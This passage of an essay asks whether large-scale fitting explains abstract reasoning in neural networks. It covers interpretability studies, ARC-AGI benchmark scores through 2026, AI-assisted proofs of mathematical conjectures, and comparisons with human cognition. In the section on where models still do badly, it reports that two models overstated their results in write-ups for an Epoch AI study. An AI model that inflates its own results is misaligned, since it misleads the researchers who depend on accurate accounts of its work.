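With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse and continue it. With only two, it has to work out how the planet's motion is changing at that moment. For a short time step, the calculation is:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

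The acceleration comes from gravity, so a network restricted to two positions needs something like Newton's law. But networks given more past positions made smaller errors over long stretches, because fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Training only for accurate prediction therefore does not favor Newton's account over Kepler's.

Kepler's ellipse is also a rule, and a short one. The network with 100 positions seems to have found the geometry of the orbits, so it would be wrong to say it merely interpolates. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network with Newton's law could cope with truly unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. Their regressions, like those in brain studies, show only that information is present, not that the network uses it. Removing the force from the network's activity, as Nanda and colleagues did with angles, would be a better test of whether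 the network uses it.

### Sums in a language model

Large language models are harder to examine than these small networks, but in 2025 Anthropic traced how one of its models adds numbers. According to a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the model used a collection of learned shortcuts rather than the method taught in schools. Some of these worked like entries in a table. One shortcut became active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and favoured answers ending in 5.

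A lookup table for the last digit of a sum works even for sums the model has never seen, although it looks like memorising. The table needs only 100 entries, one for each pair of final digits, however long the numbers are. Other parts of the model must supply the remaining digits. People who add by hand also rely on memorised sums of single digits, so a lookup table can be part of a rule.

In the same study, the researchers also changed the model's activity while it worked. For example, when they replaced the activity for finding a word's opposite with the activity for finding a synonym, the model gave a synonym instead. The model was evidently using these internal parts, but this is much weaker evidence for a complete rule than the tests on the addition network.

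Hasson and colleagues' claim that networks don't use the rules found in them is therefore false as a general statement. They also make a more modest claim, that a network can predict well without the rule that generated its data, which Vafa and colleagues' results support. Whether a network uses the rule depends on the data, the objective, the design and the regularisation, not simply on the number of weights. The network that Hasson and colleagues trained on a sine curve had 18 weights per example and failed outside its training range, while Nanda and colleagues' network had 59 per example and learned a working method based on sines and cosines.

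A model with far more weights than examples can end up computing a short rule, which weakens the contrast between direct-fit and ideal-fit models. This matters less for faces, where Hasson and colleagues doubt that any short rule exists. Grammar is a harder case for them, because a network fitted to sentences could in principle learn and use rules about phrases.

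## Whether abstract reasoning lies beyond fitting, 2017 to 2026

Networks can learn an exact rule from enough examples, but people can work out an unfamiliar rule from two or three, or prove something that nobody has proved before. In 2020, critics of deep learning and supporters of direct fit largely agreed that fitting alone would not give a machine these abilities.

### What fitting was supposed to lack

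The best-known version of the objection comes from *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016), which a journal published with replies in 2017. The paper argues that machines need causal models of the world, which support explanation as well as recognition. It also argues that machines should start from intuitive theories of physics and psychology, and learn new tasks quickly by recombining what they already know. Lake and his colleagues hoped to combine neural networks with more structured models.

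Elton collected cases that seemed to prove the critics right. A DeepMind program played Atari games better than people but failed at Breakout when researchers moved the paddle 3% higher. A Google program matched doctors at diagnosing eye disease in the laboratory but did very poorly in Thai clinics, where the lighting was bad and the images were less sharp. Elton thought a trained diagnostician would have adapted.

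Hasson and colleagues conceded that mathematics and logic "seem out of reach" for direct-fit models, but added that System 2 has no other substrate to arise from. They also doubted that anyone knew how far it goes beyond System 1. Networks were already starting to learn calculus and to translate, which people had once counted as deliberate thinking. In written comments to TechTalks, Hasson and Nastase said that symbolic computing might be a relevant description at some level, but that human System 2 "emerges from neural networks".

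Even if reasoning happens entirely in neurons, the substrate argument doesn't show that people learned to reason by fitting. Similarly, a spreadsheet runs entirely on transistors, but nobody could learn how spreadsheets work by studying transistors.

Elton made the boldest prediction, that certain kinds of extrapolation would always be beyond deep learning. He meant extrapolation in the strict sense of handling a new situation without first taking in any new data. He suggested asking, as everyday tests, what would happen if someone poured bleach into a car's fuel tank, or if the United States cut off all trade with France tomorrow. GPT-2 was very bad at such questions, and GPT-3 was much better but still made mistakes. The AI researcher Chris Olah had speculated that larger networks would eventually form "crisp abstractions". Elton doubted this because the abstractions he saw in the networks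 of 2020 were brittle.

### Puzzles that practice should not help with

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that a measure of intelligence must take account of what the test-taker already knows and how much it has practised. He wanted a test that a program could not pass just by having seen more than a person has, so he designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 handmade visual puzzles. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge that people are thought to be born with, such as the idea that objects exist and can be counted.

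An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to remove every shape except the largest. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a solver cannot succeed by copying the answer from a similar-looking grid in another puzzle.

Researchers competed to solve the puzzles in a three-month contest in 2020. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) concluded that the challenge was still "wide open". A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, kept the same format.

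ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, consists of games. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the foundation that runs the tests, its designers wanted to test exploration, planning and memory as well as reasoning. A player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but no explanation of the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the scoring, which compares the number of actions a program needs on each level with the number people need when they first play. Actions spent finding out how the game works count too, so a program that completes a level by trying everything scores badly.

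The table gives some of the leading scores. The figures for ARC-AGI-3 come from the standard test setup.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | March 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 contest | Best entry | 24.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2026 contest | Fields Model | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.5% |
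| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Summer 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

In March 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) cautioned against reading too much into the rise. Contest entries, which have to run offline on modest hardware, were still far behind the companies' models, so the gains might have come largely from spending more on computing. That gap has since almost closed. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best contest entry went from 24% to 91% in a year.

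The survey's other concern, which is harder to dismiss, is that companies can generate enormous numbers of artificial puzzles for training, so a "new" puzzle may closely resemble one that a model has practised. Lake and Baroni's network learned to handle new grammars in much this way, after practice on 100,000 others. If the models improved this way, ARC no longer controls for experience as Chollet intended. But their improvement would be a success for direct fit, since Hasson and colleagues had argued that broad enough sampling turns extrapolation into interpolation.

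### The same model with a better memory

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on what a model retains between moves. Under the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes. An alternative setup also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. Switching to this setup raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score from 70.3% to 100% and Gemini 4 Argon's from 49.8% to 97.5%.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the effect in July. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the standard setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six once it could keep its reasoning. Human players remember why they made their last move, so letting the model keep its reasoning arguably makes the comparison with people fairer.

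The models also seem to solve the games by a method that critics of fitting had asked for. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 translated tasks into algebra and came up with equations for reflections. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Greg Kamradt describes how GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it made up, and used them to plan. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. These equations and rules look much like the crisp abstractions that Olah expected, although we can't tell from what a model writes how its weights produced it.

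In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) use software that requires a model to write its theory of the game as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan moves inside it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% on the public games under the standard setup and 95% with this software, with no change to its weights. The comparison slightly overstates the software's benefit, because they replayed the games with low scores at a higher setting and kept the better result.

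ARC tests only part of what Elton had in mind. He wanted a system to cope without new data, but each puzzle comes with new examples and each game lets the player experiment. Mathematics is closer to his test, because a proof needs no observations.

### Conjectures settled in 2026

By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, according to OpenAI. The conjecture dates from the 1970s and concerns graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. It states that if removing any single line would not cut the graph in two, one can choose closed loops so that every line belongs to exactly two of them.

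A cube makes this easy to see. It has 12 edges, and the loops are the outlines of its six faces:

6 faces × 4 edges = 24 = 2 × 12 edges

Each edge lies between two faces, so the outlines cover it exactly twice. The same trick works for any graph without bridges that can be drawn on paper without lines crossing, with the regions of the drawing as faces. Many graphs can't be drawn this way, so they have no ready-made faces. Mathematicians had handled various special kinds, but checking more graphs would never have settled the matter, because there are infinitely many. The new argument covers them all.

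Other results came in quick succession:

- In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected the maximum to grow only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof.
- In July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable refuted the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions.
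- In September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.
- In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread.

The Jacobian counterexample bears most directly on the phrase "brute force". The Jacobian conjecture is about formulas, built from sums and products, that move points around. One such formula sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and another undoes this move by sending (u, v) back to (u − v², v). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a formula stretches space near each point, and for the first formula it equals 1 everywhere. According to the conjecture, whenever the determinant of such a formula is a constant other than zero, another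 formula built from sums and products can undo it.

A single formula with a constant determinant that sends two different points to the same place is enough to refute the Jacobian conjecture. Anyone can check such a formula with some algebra, but there are far too many candidates to try at random. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to have been found by brute-force search.

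People contributed to some of this work, though how much is sometimes disputed. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 AI agents had found the Navier–Stokes solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies seeing it. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge published a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force.

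The results refute the broad idea that systems built on trained networks can't do original abstract reasoning. They also rule out calculus as an example of what such systems can't do, since these proofs demand much more than applying known rules in a new context. But they don't test Hasson and Nastase's other example, discovering a law of nature from a few observations. A mathematical proof, unlike Einstein's prediction about starlight, doesn't have to match the physical world, so Elton's claim could still hold for new theories in physics.

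### Where the models still do badly

Research also involves deciding which questions are worth asking and whether an answer is good. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups.

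In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two questions from research not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

These failures are consistent with the successes in mathematics. A computer can often check within minutes whether a proof is valid, whereas an experiment on training methods is slow and expensive, and no program can certify that its result is interesting. However, the studies by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues were small, and both used models that have since been superseded. The designers of the next ARC test, due in early 2027, want to measure the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones, which they call the "invention gap".

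Perception has also turned out to be a weak point, which few people expected in 2020. Hasson's group and Elton had both held that fitting explains seeing but might not explain reasoning. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right repeatedly and on slight variations of a question. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. More reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

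Kelly and colleagues built their questions from ones that some model had got wrong, so the 73% partly reflects how they chose the questions. It is also a share of the errors, so it doesn't mean that models misread most pictures. Xie and Alanwar offer a possible explanation for the weakness. When they gave six vision-language models pictures and text that disagreed, many answers copied the text. They also trained a robot-control model on pictures with an added visual tag that always identified the task. The model never learned to use the tag, because the written instructions already fitted the data.

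That would be the kind of failure direct fit predicts, since training taught the model only what its objective required. The exam would not, then, prove that fitting can't produce good vision. FaceNet could improve on its objective only by using the images of faces, and it learned to tell faces apart.

### Was it all fitting?

The case that large-scale fitting was enough is that the abilities appeared when companies trained large networks on more data and more kinds of task. Nobody programmed intuitive physics or a theory of objects into these models, though Lake and his co-authors had thought this necessary. Small networks can benefit too. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 36% on the public ranking for ARC-AGI-2. That score would have won the previous year's contest if the model had done equally well on the hidden puzzles.

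Attempts to do without neural networks have had less success. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that searches for the shortest set of instructions that reproduces a puzzle's examples. It solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of computing for each. Combined with the network that had won in 2025, it reached 32%. Case and Danger regard this as proof that symbolic reasoning adds something, and the program does remarkably well for so little computing. A version of it also rediscovered known equations in physics and biology from sparse, noisy measurements. On the puzzles, however, it relies on basic visual concepts supplied by its designers, and it remains far behind the best systems.

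A defender of fitting can also argue that the proofs interpolate between techniques in the training data, but this defence is as circular as it was for faces, because nobody could have said in advance that a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture lay between existing proofs. Calling the proofs interpolation would not diminish them, since human mathematicians also combine known techniques.

Others argue that the machines succeeded because they stopped relying on brute-force fitting. ARC Prize (2025) called AI reasoning systems a new technology on a par with the invention of language models, and highlighted "refinement loops", in which a system proposes an answer, tests it and improves it. The relevant additions to plain next-word training are reinforcement learning, search and computer proof-checking.

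Of these, reinforcement learning is the weakest candidate for an exception to fitting. It lets a model find solutions that no human example contains, but training still adjusts the weights to improve a score. Hasson and colleagues mention it as an appealing alternative to training on human labels.

Unlike fitting, search and checking can happen while every weight stays fixed. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to the 2026 contest that never trains its model on the test games. Its agents test a hypothesis about a game's rules with a few moves, then record in files which rules they have confirmed and which they have ruled out. This closely matches the conjecture and refutation that Elton contrasted with fitting.

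A calculation shows why neither half would get far alone. Suppose a trained model's attempts at a proof are right once in 1,000 times, and a checker catches every mistake. The chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

If the attempts came instead from a program that has learned nothing and is right once in a trillion times, the same 10,000 attempts would have about a one in 100 million chance of success. Search can turn a rare good guess into a reliable result only if training has first made the good guess likely enough. Actual numbers would differ, because real attempts are not independent and a good system learns from its failures.

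Whether Elton's prediction was right therefore depends on what he meant by deep learning. If he meant a network that produces its answer in a single pass, the record of 2026 offers little evidence either way, because the systems that proved theorems did much more than that. If he meant any system whose ideas come from a trained network, he was wrong about mathematics. He had also written that programmers would first have to solve the problem of making a machine generate good explanations. Programmers instead trained networks, let them reason before answering, and gave them tools to test the results. The networks produced the conjectures without a hand-written program for generating explanations.

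Lake and his co-authors were somewhat closer to being right. They had recommended combining networks with structured models, and a network that writes a program to represent a game is such a combination. But they expected engineers to build in more of the structure.

### Machines that reason and people who reason

Both readings are about what machines can do, so a person could accept either and still deny that the machines reveal how people reason.

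Neuroscience gives some support to this third view. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson reviewed brain scans and studies of people with brain damage. Arithmetic and logic problems engage different parts of the brain from reading and listening, and produce little response in the areas that respond strongly to language. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their ability to produce and understand language, can still reason. Xie and Alanwar list arithmetic, algebra and thinking about other people's minds among the abilities that survive.

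This finding limits what the earlier brain recordings can show. The studies that matched GPT-2 to the brain recorded activity mostly in language areas while people followed stories. Even a perfect match there would not be evidence about the areas that handle algebra. The finding also makes models that reason by writing out long chains of words seem unlike people, who apparently need no words to do a sum.

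The contrast is only partial on both sides. Xie and Alanwar point to models that reason in images, or in lists of numbers that never become words, and do better on several tasks than models that reason in words. The patients with aphasia had learned arithmetic before they lost language, quite possibly through language. The separation between language and reasoning areas also has no bearing on how either developed, since a brain could learn both to speak and to reason by fitting, but in different areas.

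Some evidence points to a similarity between human and machine reasoning. Andrea de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, gave people and models the same problems from seven kinds of reasoning task. Models wrote longer chains of reasoning on the problems that took people longer, and also on the kinds of task that took people longer. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues objected that a correlation doesn't establish a shared cause.

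Their objection is fair, because almost any method takes longer on harder problems. Adding 48 and 75 takes more steps than adding 4 and 5, whether a person adds in columns or counts on her fingers. The result would be stronger evidence if the models also took longer on problems that are hard for people for some peculiarly human reason, such as having to hold too much in mind at once. Finding that models and people make the same mistakes would be stronger evidence still.

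People and language models also differ in experience. A person who picks up an ARC game brings a lifetime of seeing and acting, while the models have trained on trillions of words, including most published mathematics. TechTalks suggests that abilities such as calculus are the accumulated work of many minds over generations and don't arise within a single network. The language models learned from the written record of that work. Their theorems show that a system trained on human discoveries can make new ones, but not that a brain could have invented calculus by fitting its own experience, or how people came to do mathematics before there was anything to read.
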